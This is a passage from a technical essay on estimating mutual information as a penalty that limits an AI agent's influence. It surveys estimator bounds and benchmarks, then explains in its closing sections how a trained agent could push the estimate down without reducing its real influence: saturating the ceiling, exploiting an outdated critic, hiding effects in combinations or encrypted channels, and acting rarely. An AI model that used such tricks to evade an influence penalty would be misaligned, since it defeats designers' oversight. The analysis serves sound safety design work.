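An agent's designer does know the policy, and therefore $H(A)$, which makes a large difference to lower certificates. The only part of the Barber–Agakov bound left to measure is the average of the observer's loss, $-\ln q(a\mid s')$. McAllester and Stratos give a standard result for this kind of average. If the loss always lies between 0 and $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ fresh samples is within

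$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its true mean.

Suppose the agent chooses all 1,000 tokens at random, so its policy has an entropy of about 10,820 nats, and the outcome always contains a readable copy. An observer puts half the probability on the message in the copy and spreads the other half evenly over all possible messages. The observer's loss is 0.7 nats every time and cannot exceed 10,821. With a million samples and 99% confidence, the margin of error is 17.6 nats, so the lower certificate is about $10{,}820 - 0.7 - 17.6 = 10{,}801$ nats. That is more than 300 times the distribution-free ceiling of 32.6. This is consistent with the theorem because the certificate is valid only for a policy with the stated entropy.

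Designers with a good enough observer can therefore prove large violations. But knowing the policy helps much less with certifying an upper bound, because it does not rule out the coin-toss table.

### The difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that gives up guarantees for accuracy. It uses the identity $I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$ and trains one model, $q(s')$, to predict outcomes without seeing the action and another, $q(s'\mid a)$, to predict them from the action. The estimate is the difference between their average losses:

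$$\hat I_{\mathrm{DoE}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln q(s'_i) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln q(s'_i\mid a_i).$$

Each model's expected loss is at least as large as the entropy it is used to estimate, and a bounded loss can be estimated well from samples. But the formula is the variational marginal bound with a learned response, so errors in the two models shift the estimate in opposite directions, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

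McAllester and Stratos tested the method on 128 pairs of correlated Gaussians with a true MI of 106.3 nats. It estimated 104.2 nats with both Gaussian models, which have the correct form, and logistic models, which do not. InfoNCE gave 4.85 nats, the most it can give with batches of 128. Training used 384,000 samples, from which a distribution-free lower bound could certify at most 30.7 nats. However, they tuned every estimator's settings using the true answer, which a designer would not have.

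For text, the estimated MI was about 83 nats for pairs of related news articles and 38 nats for English–German translations. Shuffling the pairs should reduce the MI to zero, and the estimates fell to $-1.6$ and $-1.8$ nats. Nobody knows the true MI for the original pairs.

As with vCLUB, the estimate can be far too low if the second model doesn't learn what the actions do. With the coin-toss table, both models would give each outcome a probability of one half, and the estimate would be zero instead of 0.693. To rule this out, the designer would need to prove a lower bound on $H(S'\mid A)$, meaning that no model could predict the outcomes much better. McAllester and Stratos write that they can't rule out "superintelligent models" that would reduce the loss dramatically. They describe a lower bound on entropy as a proof that superintelligence does not exist, and are not surprised that such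 proofs are infeasible.

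## How far current estimators err in high dimensions

No method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every distribution, but some may be accurate on a given designer's data. Researchers measure accuracy by running estimators on data whose MI they know. InfoNCE was within 0.02 nats of the true value in one such test and underestimated it by more than 120 nats in another, so it matters what made the second test hard.

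### Dimension, size and shape

People often say that MI is hard to estimate "in high dimensions", but this runs together three difficulties that can occur separately.

The difficulty of estimating MI can depend on the number of measured values, the size of the MI, and the shape of the dependence. A camera watching a single crate records thousands of pixels, even if the robot affects only one underlying quantity, the crate's position. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of $1-10^{-9}$ have an MI of 10 nats, although each is a single number. The coin-toss table has an MI of only 0.693 nats and a yes-or-no outcome, but the link between messages and outcomes has no pattern for an estimator to learn.

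Large MI is hard to estimate accurately even without the other two difficulties. Foresti and colleagues point out that for a Gaussian pair, a small error $\Delta\rho$ in the correlation changes the MI by roughly $e^{2I}\Delta\rho$. At $\rho = 1-10^{-6}$ the MI is 6.56 nats, but if the computer rounds $\rho$ up to 1, the computed MI is infinite.

For a penalty, an estimate that is too low permits too much influence, and one that is too high makes the agent give up useful control. It also matters whether the error differs between policies. When the agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\hat I$, adding the same amount to every policy's estimate doesn't change which policy is best, and if the estimate is always half the true MI, doubling $\lambda$ corrects for it. Both errors do matter when the designer sets a limit in nats. An estimate that hits a ceiling, as InfoNCE did with the crates, does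 more damage because the penalty stops growing as the true MI rises.

### Why large MI makes estimates unstable

The Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ bounds both need the average of $e^f$ over shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon proved that this average is extremely noisy when MI is large, even if the critic $f$ is perfect.

A perfect critic knows the ratio

$$r(a,s') = \frac{p(a,s')}{p(a)\,p(s')}.$$

Its mean over shuffled pairs is 1, because multiplying $r$ by $p(a)p(s')$ gives the joint distribution, which sums to 1. The variance of $r$ over shuffled pairs is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}[r^2]-1$. One of the two factors of $r$ converts the average over shuffled pairs into an average over real ones:

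$$\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}[r^2] = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[e^{\ln r}\big] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln r]} = e^{I}.$$

The inequality is Jensen's, and the last step uses the definition of MI as the average of $\ln r$ over real pairs. Averaging over $n$ independent shuffled pairs divides the variance by $n$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\right] \ge \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}.$$

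The NWJ estimate subtracts this average from an average over separately drawn real pairs, so its variance is at least as large as that of this average alone. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate takes the logarithm of the average, and for large $n$ its variance has the same lower bound.

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions with equal probability and the outcome is an exact copy of the action. The MI is $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.91$ nats. The ratio $r$ is 1,000 for a matching pair and zero for any other, and one shuffled pair in 1,000 matches by chance. With 100 shuffled pairs, about 90% of batches contain no match, and the NWJ estimate is 7.91 nats, one too high. About 9% of batches contain one match, and the estimate drops to $-2.09$. The estimates average out to the correct value across batches, but a penalty based on a single batch would usually be slightly too large and would occasionally turn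 negative, rewarding the agent for having complete control.

For the 20 crates, with an MI of 16.6 nats, the theorem gives a variance of at least $1.6\times10^7/n$. Reducing the standard deviation to one nat would therefore take at least 16 million shuffled pairs. The actual requirement is far larger, because for Gaussian variables the average of $r$ over real pairs is exactly $e^{2I}$. This makes the variance $(e^{2I}-1)/n$, or about $2.7\times10^{14}/n$, so a standard deviation of one nat would take about 270 trillion pairs.

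A worse critic can have a lower variance, but as Song and Ermon note, its bound is then looser. They proposed a compromise called SMILE, which limits $e^f$ to the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$ in the average over shuffled pairs:

$$I_{\mathrm{SMILE}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[f] - \ln\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[\min(\max(e^{f},e^{-\tau}),e^{\tau})\big].$$

The variance of the clipped average is at most $(e^\tau-e^{-\tau})^2/4n$, whatever the MI. (The paper's version leaves out the square, apparently by mistake.) But SMILE is no longer a lower bound on the MI. With a perfect critic, the clipped average lies between $e^{-\tau}$ and $1+e^{-\tau}$, so at $\tau = 5$ SMILE can be up to 5 nats too high but at most 0.007 too low. In the example with 1,000 actions, it would give 8.77 nats instead of the true 6.91. The critic also needs a different training objective, because SMILE's first term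 can grow without limit while its second cannot. Song and Ermon trained the critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.

These estimators were tested on 20 pairs of Gaussian variables, then again with one variable in each pair cubed, which leaves the mutual information (MI) unchanged. The results below are for a true MI of 8 nats and batches of 64, and they give the absolute value of the bias.

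| Estimator | Bias, Gaussian | Variance, Gaussian | Bias, cubed | Variance, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 2.30 | 16.50 | 3.21 | 0.93 |
| SMILE, $\tau=1$ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| SMILE, $\tau=5$ | 0.54 | 0.31 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.14 | 0.16 | 2.93 | 1.02 |

InfoNCE's estimates are steady but far too low, because they can't exceed 4.16 nats at this batch size. The last row comes from normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn complicated data into Gaussian noise and can therefore compute the probability of any data point. They had the smallest bias on Gaussian data but missed by almost 3 nats after cubing, which changes neither the dimension nor the MI. The tests used fresh samples at every training step, so they show how the estimators behave with practically unlimited data.

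### Self-consistency tests on images

Nobody knows the true MI between parts of real photographs, but any correct estimate has to obey certain rules. Song and Ermon tested four estimators against three of these rules on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). One variable was an image and the other was its top $t$ rows. The estimators were InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a generative estimator built from variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress images and reconstruct them.

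| Rule | Set-up | Correct result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The second variable contains nothing of the image | Zero | All gave about zero except the autoencoders |
| Data processing | Two copies of one image, with the top $t$ rows of one and $t-3$ rows of the other | Same as for one image | MINE failed on MNIST and the autoencoders on CIFAR-10 |
| Additivity | Two unrelated images, with the top $t$ rows of each | Twice the value for one image | Only the autoencoders passed, except when $t$ was very small |

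For large $t$, the additivity ratio for InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE fell to about 1 instead of 2, so the estimate for two unrelated images was about the same as for one. Song and Ermon suggest that saturation of the training objective may be partly responsible. Saturation would also explain why InfoNCE did well in the data-processing test, since an estimate already at its ceiling can't rise when someone adds a redundant copy.

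In further tests, the second variable was a randomly enlarged, rotated or shifted version of a digit. InfoNCE's additivity ratio was 1.00 in all three cases. The ratio ranged from 1.04 to 1.50 for SMILE with $\tau=5$, and from 1.28 to 1.89 for the autoencoders. MINE's ratio for rotation was 2.09, close to 2, but in the same test a redundant copy raised its estimate by 30%, which violates the data-processing rule.

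When an estimator fails additivity, the penalty for controlling two separate systems can be the same as for controlling one. Suppose an agent operates a city's power grid and, through unrelated actions, its water supply. Each has an MI of 6 nats with the agent's actions, so the total is 12. At $\lambda = 2$ the penalty should be 24. If the additivity ratio is 1, the penalty is only 12, and an agent that already controls the grid can take over the water supply with no added penalty. At SMILE's lowest ratio of 1.04, taking over the water supply would add 0.48 to the penalty instead of 12.

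Adding up separate mutual information estimates can fail badly when the systems are related. Suppose one server holds an encrypted copy of the agent's message and a second server holds the random key. Each server alone has zero mutual information with the message, but together they reveal all of it.

The autoencoders' failure on independence has the opposite effect, because their estimate is too high when the true MI is zero. The agent would then be penalized for influence it doesn't have.

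### The July 2026 benchmark

Newer estimators avoid some of these problems but have others. In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven methods of three types. KSG and WKL are nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate how densely the data are packed from the distances between samples. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are variational methods. MINDE-C and MINDE-J are generative methods that use diffusion models.

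One group of tests used simple variables whose MI is known, with each side transformed by invertible functions, some of them learned by neural networks. Another used pairs of real images that shared only one known property, such as the digit shown or the brightness. The next table gives average estimates over ten runs, each with 100,000 training samples. Each pair of variables adds 2 nats, so 4, 16 and 64 pairs have true MIs of 8, 32 and 128 nats.

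| Estimator | Gaussian, 8 nats | Gaussian, 32 nats | Gaussian, 128 nats | Uniform, 128 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 7.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| WKL | 8.2 | 25.0 | 60.7 | 10.1 |
| InfoNCE | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| MINE | 6.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| NWJ | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MINDE-C | 7.8 | 31.0 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| MINDE-J | 7.8 | 31.8 | 103.1 | 30.9 |

The variational estimates stay below 10 nats however large the true MI becomes. KSG is even worse for a penalty because its estimate eventually falls as the true MI rises, from 8.9 nats at a true value of 16 to 5.0 at a true value of 128. With KSG, a robot that precisely controlled 64 crates would receive a smaller penalty than one that controlled eight. WKL's averages look better, but at a true MI of 32 nats its standard deviation between runs was about 30.

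The diffusion estimators come much closer on Gaussian data. The uniform data in the last column come from applying an invertible transformation to each Gaussian variable. This leaves the MI at 128 nats, but MINDE-C's estimate drops by half. Foresti and colleagues attribute this gap entirely to the change in each variable's marginal distribution.

With small samples, the diffusion estimators go wrong in the other direction. These are the estimates for four Gaussian pairs, with a true MI of 8 nats:

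| Estimator | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| WKL | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| InfoNCE | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| MINE | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| MINDE-C | 360.2 | 28.9 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MINDE-J | 46.8 | 14.3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

The formula behind MINDE-C helps to explain the overestimates. A diffusion model adds noise to data and learns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy data point would become more probable. MINDE-C learns one score for outcomes on their own, $\hat s(x_t)$, and another for outcomes given the action, $\hat s(x_t\mid a)$, where $x_t$ is the outcome after noise has been added for a time $t$. The estimate adds up the squared difference between them:

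$$\hat I = \frac12\int_{t_0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat s(x_t\mid a)-\hat s(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt.$$

If the action has no effect, the two true scores are identical, so any difference between the learned scores is error. Squaring that difference makes it positive, so the estimate is too high. On 16-number summaries of CIFAR-10 images with a true MI of zero, MINDE-C was off by 0.07 nats and MINDE-J by 4.06. At $\lambda=2$, a penalty based on MINDE-J would be about 8 for an agent with no influence.

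When data are plentiful and the MI is large, the starting time $t_0$ causes an error in the other direction. The integral has to start slightly above zero, so it misses any dependence finer than the noise at $t_0$. Foresti and colleagues show that for a Gaussian pair with a correlation of $1-10^{-9}$, much of the MI disappears almost as soon as the noise begins.

Some flow-based methods avoid these scores by transforming the actions and the outcomes separately into Gaussian variables and calculating the MI from the correlations between them. This estimate is correct if each pair of transformed variables is jointly Gaussian. If the variables are Gaussian separately but not jointly, the estimate is too low, because a Gaussian has the highest joint entropy for given correlations, and higher joint entropy means lower MI.

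Complicated dependence causes errors even in few dimensions. With one to three pairs of variables, 10,000 samples and a true MI of 3 nats, MINE's average error was 0.05 nats on Gaussian data but 1.00 nat on data where the two sides copy each other except during failures. InfoNCE did about as badly on the copying data. When the true MI was 10 nats, every method was off by at least 3.6 nats on that data. For discrete outcomes, WKL's error equalled the true MI at almost every level, as if it had returned zero.

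On 50,000 pairs of raw MNIST images that shared only their digit, the true MI was 2.3 nats, and MINE was off by 0.40 nats and MINDE-C by 0.51. When brightness linked the images and the true MI was 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30 and MINDE-C by 0.93. KSG, WKL and InfoNCE took too long to run on the raw images. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the variational methods failed completely. After a separate network compressed each photograph into 16 or 512 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE came within 0.03 nats of a true MI of 2.3. KSG was almost exact on the 16-number versions.

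Compression therefore helps a lot, but it can also hide influence. Processing an outcome can never increase its MI with the action, but can reduce it. For example, a network that keeps the object in a photograph may discard the background. If the agent's side effects are in the background, the MI estimate will be too low even if it is perfectly accurate for the compressed outcome.

Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods are best in low dimensions. Variational methods work well when MI is low and the data has been suitably compressed, while diffusion methods do better when MI is high and there are plenty of samples. To use this advice, a designer has to know roughly how large the MI is before estimating it.

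### Many measurements with few underlying factors

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, report much better results for high-dimensional data generated from a few hidden variables. They generated ten correlated pairs of hidden variables with a total MI of 2.77 nats (4 bits), then passed each side's ten variables through a fixed random neural network with 500 outputs. With only 256 samples, their method estimated the MI at $2.84\pm0.14$ nats.

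The method uses InfoNCE with a critic that first compresses each variable to a few numbers. During training, the estimate on held-out data rises, then collapses as the critic starts to memorize its training samples. The method stops at the peak but reports the estimate on the training data, because the held-out estimate tends to be too low. It also repeats the procedure on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample. If the trend is too curved to extrapolate, the method reports failure. Another check is to increase how many numbers the critic keeps for each variable until the estimate stops rising.

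When the random networks produced ten numbers per side, all the estimators gave values that were too low, even with unlimited data, but with 500 numbers they were accurate. The number of measurements was therefore not the main obstacle. Abdelaleem and colleagues think that networks with few outputs destroy some of the information that networks with more outputs preserve.

The number of hidden variables did matter. When the same 2.77 nats were spread over 100 hidden pairs, still with 500 measurements, the method recovered only part of the MI from about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden pairs, its estimate stayed far too low, because each pair has a correlation of only about 0.11, which is hard to distinguish from chance. For a simplified Gaussian model, the paper derives the number of samples needed to detect any MI at all, which grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden pairs divided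 by the MI. The formula gives about 550 samples for 100 pairs and 18,000 for 500 pairs, and an accurate estimate takes many more.

This is encouraging for a robot that moves a few crates in front of a camera, because the crates' positions are the only hidden variables, however many pixels the camera has. It is less encouraging for an agent that writes code or thousands of different messages. If the agent's influence consists of many weak effects, the estimate can be close to zero even when the total influence is not.

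The good results also hold only up to moderate MI. At 5.5 nats (8 bits), InfoNCE reached its ceiling of 4.85 nats, and SMILE overestimated badly as the sample grew. One version of SMILE remained accurate. It adds noise to the compressed variables, which keeps the critic from memorizing individual samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues report success with this version up to about 7 nats.

Other methods did poorly on the ten-variable test, where the true value is 2.77 nats. KSG gave between about 0.7 and 1.9 nats, and the diffusion estimators gave 91 and 285 nats with 16,384 samples. That many samples would have been more than enough in the benchmark's test with four Gaussian pairs, so the number a diffusion estimator needs evidently depends heavily on the data.

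The warning system is useful but can miss errors. On a standard test with spiral-shaped data and a true MI of 1.02 nats, the method gave $0.69\pm0.04$ with a small critic, and this estimate passed the numerical check for curvature. A larger critic gave $0.99\pm0.05$. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the same procedure to another estimator with 256 samples, an estimate of $0.79\pm0.10$ nats instead of 2.77 passed the check. They noticed the error because of how the fitted line missed the data, and added a second check. Even on the main ten-variable test, the estimate was slightly low with more data, at $2.56\pm0.07$ nats from 16,384 samples.

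Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that their method never significantly overestimated MI in their experiments, which they consider crucial for avoiding false positives in science. They regard modest underestimates as a minor concern because these shrink with more data. For a safety penalty, however, underestimates are the more serious error, because a designer who misses a weak dependence may approve an agent with more influence than the limit allows.

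### An estimator trained on other datasets

The neural methods described so far all train a new network for each dataset. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to predict MI directly from any set of samples. The training data were 625,000 synthetic datasets from 16 families of distributions, each labelled with its true MI. Each dataset had 10 to 500 samples, 2 to 32 dimensions and an MI of up to about 40 nats.

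They then tested it on 2,340 new datasets, some from families it had seen in training and some from families it had not. The table gives the root mean squared error, in nats, for datasets with 300 to 500 samples. VCE and FMMI are recent flow-based methods.

| Estimator | Families seen in training | New families |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| FMMI | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| VCE | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| MINDE | 5.0 | 6.0 |
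| KSG | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| InfoNCE | 5.7 | 7.1 |

The distinction between familiar and new families applies only to MIST, since the other methods here don't learn from the training collection. Gritsai and colleagues emphasize the comparison with KSG, whose mean squared error on new families was about five times MIST's. FMMI's was 2.5 times MIST's. Between the smallest and largest datasets, MIST's mean squared error fell from 3.1 to 0.28 on familiar families but rose from 8.0 to 8.8 on new ones.

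MIST doesn't have the usual tendency to underestimate high MI. Its average error was close to zero in most tests, and it overestimated MI when there were many dimensions and few samples. KSG underestimated MI at medium and high dimensions. But large errors in both directions can still average to zero. Because MIST is trained to minimize squared error, its best possible prediction is the average MI of the training distributions that could have produced the data. When the samples carry little information about MI, MIST should therefore overestimate it for agents with unusually little influence and underestimate it for agents with unusually high influence.

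A second version of the network predicts a range instead of a single number. On familiar distribution families, its ranges were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that the true MI fell below each predicted level about as often as it should. They remained fairly well calibrated on new families. In a larger test, the models' 95% intervals contained the true MI only about 80% of the time, though this was still roughly twice KSG's rate. Calibration is averaged over the test distributions, so the top of a range isn't a guaranteed upper bound for any particular agent.

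Gritsai and colleagues also ran Song and Ermon's self-consistency tests. MIST approximately passed the independence test but failed data processing and additivity, with ratios that varied widely across cases. An estimator with a ceiling at least errs predictably, because the agent incurs no extra penalty for mutual information above a known level. With MIST, a designer could not tell in advance whether adding a second, unrelated system would double the penalty, leave it unchanged or do something else.

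## How an agent can lower the estimate without lowering its influence

Benchmarks test estimators on fixed data. Under a penalty, training keeps changing the agent that produces the data, and it favours whatever changes lower the estimate. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a cleaning robot. Bleach consumption normally tracks how much the robot cleans, but if the robot's reward depends on bleach consumption, it may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure can stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

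### The loop between policy and critic

When the estimate is a lower bound, training has two parts that work against each other:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\hat I_f(\pi)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the critic $f$ to raise the estimate, which tightens the bound. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to earn reward while lowering the estimate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, describe the same loop for a related task, in which a network has to summarize data about people without revealing, for example, their race. For an agent, each round has three steps:

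1. Run the current policy and record the actions and outcomes.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the critic several times to raise $\hat I$.
3. Hold the critic fixed and update the policy to raise $R-\lambda\hat I$.

Cheng and colleagues use a similar loop to minimize vCLUB, but they train the model $q$ to predict outcomes, not to raise the estimate.

If step 2 always found the best possible critic, and the bound could reach the MI, step 3 would lower the true MI. Otherwise, the policy follows a different gradient:

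$$\nabla_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\hat I\big)=\nabla_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda I\big)+\lambda\,\nabla_\pi\big(I-\hat I\big).$$

The last term pushes the policy towards behaviour whose MI the estimator underestimates. Gradient descent does this without the agent having to understand the critic or intend to deceive it. Even blind search can exploit an objective this way. Amodei and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm that was meant to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

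The gap between $I$ and $\hat I$ can grow in at least five ways.

### A penalty with a ceiling

InfoNCE can't exceed $\ln K$, so a penalty based on it can't exceed $\lambda\ln K$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $K = 512$, an agent can lose at most 0.62.

A control panel with $N$ settings shows what happens near this ceiling. Suppose the agent uses the settings equally often and the outcome reproduces the setting exactly, so the MI is $\ln N$. The best critic gives a full score to a matching setting and zero to any other. It can therefore identify which sample in the batch produced an outcome, unless that sample's setting appears more than once.

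| Settings | True MI | Best InfoNCE estimate | Penalty | Penalty using true MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 4.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.92 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 6.20 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 6.24 | 0.62 | 1.38 |

Moving from a thousand settings to a million doubles the true MI but raises the penalty by only 0.03. If the finer control earns even 0.04 more reward, the agent does better by taking it. Increasing $\lambda$ raises the maximum penalty and penalizes ordinary, harmless control more heavily, but the penalty still stops growing at the same MI.

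The critic also stops learning near the ceiling. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, show why. For an outcome $s'_i$, the gradient of InfoNCE with respect to the critic's parameters is

$$\nabla f(a_i,s'_i)-\sum_j w_j\,\nabla f(a_j,s'_i),$$

where $w_j$ is the share of the total score that the critic gives to candidate $j$. As the estimate approaches $\ln K$, the real partner's share approaches 1 and the other shares approach zero, so the two terms cancel. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can then swamp the little signal that remains. The policy has no gradient to follow either, since an estimate stuck at its ceiling doesn't respond to small changes in behaviour. An agent that starts training with an MI of 14 nats therefore gets almost no encouragement to reduce it to 10.

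Chen, Gan and colleagues' remedy, FlatNCE, leaves the real partner out of the sum, so the critic can keep learning after InfoNCE has reached its ceiling. FlatNCE's gradient can guide training, but its value is always exactly 1, so a designer can't compare it with a limit in nats.

### An outdated critic

A critic is trained on the agent's past behaviour, so its scores can be badly wrong once that behaviour changes. Cheng and colleagues retrain $q$ in every round for this reason. The risk depends on which version of MI the designer uses. The response to a single action in a given state, $p(s'\mid s,a)$, is set by the environment and doesn't change with the policy. But the link between an action and a state several steps later also depends on what the agent does in between.

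Take an agent that sets a lamp switch to $x = 0$ or $x = 1$ equally often. Later it can reverse the lamp's wiring. At first it never does, so the lamp's final state $y$ always equals $x$. The model $q$ has learned this imperfectly and gives a probability of 0.9 to $y = x$. The estimate is

$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}}=\ln 0.9-\tfrac12(\ln 0.9+\ln 0.1)=\tfrac12\ln 9=1.10\text{ nats}.$$

Now the agent reverses the wiring every time, so that $y = 1-x$. If nobody retrains $q$, the average over real pairs drops to $\ln 0.1$ while the average over shuffled pairs stays the same. The estimate becomes $-1.10$ nats. The true MI is 0.69 nats with either wiring, since the switch still determines the lamp's state. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent gains 0.22 in reward by rewiring the lamp.

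The agent can also lower the estimate gradually. If it randomly reverses the wiring a fraction $r$ of the time, the true MI is $\ln 2-h(r)$ and the frozen estimate is $1.10\,(1-2r)$.

| Share of times reversed | True MI | vCLUB with frozen $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.10 |

At first the penalty works as intended and the MI falls to zero. But the estimate keeps falling after that, so the policy keeps changing until the agent has full control again. Retraining the model soon enough fixes this. At $r = 0.5$, a retrained model gives both lamp states a probability of one half, which removes the incentive to change the policy further.

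Replacing negative estimates with zero only partly fixes the problem. The agent no longer gets a bonus for going past $r = 0.5$, but it gets no penalty either, so even a small task reward for controlling the lamp will lead it to go to $r = 1$.

Lower bounds have the same weakness. With the same probabilities, the estimate from a frozen Donsker–Varadhan critic drops from 0.59 to $-1.61$ nats. This is still a valid lower bound on the mutual information of 0.69 nats, but it is useless as a penalty.

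MIST, the estimator that Gritsai and colleagues trained on a large collection of synthetic datasets, computes a fresh estimate from each new set of samples without retraining, so reversing the wiring would not fool it in the same way. But an optimizer could still move the agent towards data unlike anything in that collection. Gritsai and colleagues provide a way to detect data far outside the training range, but a designer would have to make sure that it still works when the policy is being optimized.

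### Effects that depend on combinations

Even a fully trained critic can miss an effect if it processes actions and outcomes piece by piece. For example, the agent might control both switches of the hallway light described earlier and set each by an independent coin toss. The light is on when the two settings differ.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | 1/4 |
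| 0 | 1 | On | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | On | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | Off | 1/4 |

Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, and the two switches are independent of each other, so every pair of variables has an MI of zero. But the two switches together determine the light, and their joint MI with it is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats.

A critic that adds up scores for separate pairs has the form $f = g_1(x_1,y)+g_2(x_2,y)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the switches and $y$ is the light. Each pair has the same distribution in real data as in shuffled data, so the average of $f$ is the same in both. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is then

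$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^f]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[f]=0,$$

by Jensen's inequality. No amount of data or training can raise this critic's estimate above zero.

Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, tested contrastive learning on a task of this kind, identifying one string of bits from two others. Models trained only on pairs of strings stayed at chance, about 3%, however strongly the three strings depended on one another. Their model, which combines two inputs before comparing them with the third, solved the task. *SΩI* (2024), which presents a method for measuring dependence among several variables, also reports that baselines built from pairwise MI estimates fail when the dependence exists only in combinations of variables.

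The obvious solution is to give the critic the whole action and the whole outcome at once. That works for two switches, but it gets difficult with more. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied networks that had to learn whether an odd or even number of bits were 1 within an unknown subset of $d$ bits. They measured how much the training gradient varies with the choice of subset and proved that this variance is at most

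$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G$ limits how sensitive the network is to its parameters. With 30 bits, the denominator is about a billion, so the gradient says almost nothing about which subset is the right one. This holds for any network architecture. In their experiment, training at about 30 bits made no progress beyond guessing.

Such effects can still be detected despite that result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a network can learn the pattern if the subset is known in advance. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with small batches and a carefully chosen starting point can learn parities in a reasonable time. Ordinary linear algebra can also recover the subset from a few dozen noiseless examples. But a critic with standard design and training will probably miss these effects.

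The policy also learns by gradient descent, so it would probably have as much trouble inventing a 30-bit code as the critic has breaking one. But the agent doesn't have to invent a code if its environment already offers encryption. Suppose it can send instructions to another computer over either a plain connection or an encrypted one, and the critic's data include the traffic but not the key. The penalty may be as high as 0.62 with the plain connection and close to zero with the encrypted one, even though the instructions have the same effect either way. A few trials are enough for the policy to learn which connection leads to a smaller penalty.

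### Rare but large effects

An agent can also keep the estimate low by exerting influence rarely. The MI is an average over actions:

$$I(A;S')=\sum_a p(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p(s')\big).$$

Since $p(s')$ is at least $p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$, the ratio inside the divergence is at most $1/p(a)$. One action therefore contributes at most $p(a)\ln\frac{1}{p(a)}$ to the mutual information, however large its effect. For an action that the agent takes once in 10,000 decisions, this bound is 0.0009 nats.

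Estimation adds a second weakness to that of MI itself when the rare event gives the agent many options. Suppose the agent's 1,000-token message now becomes the contents of a file only once in 10,000 decisions. A message of random tokens carries 10,820 nats, so the true MI is about 1.08 nats. But 95% of batches of 512 contain no such event. When one occurs, InfoNCE gives that pair a score of at most $\ln 512 = 6.24$, which adds only $6.24/512 = 0.012$ nats to the batch average. Averaged over all batches, the event adds less than 0.001 nats to the estimate. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent's penalty for the event is therefore less than 0.0001 per decision, compared with 0.11 under the true MI.

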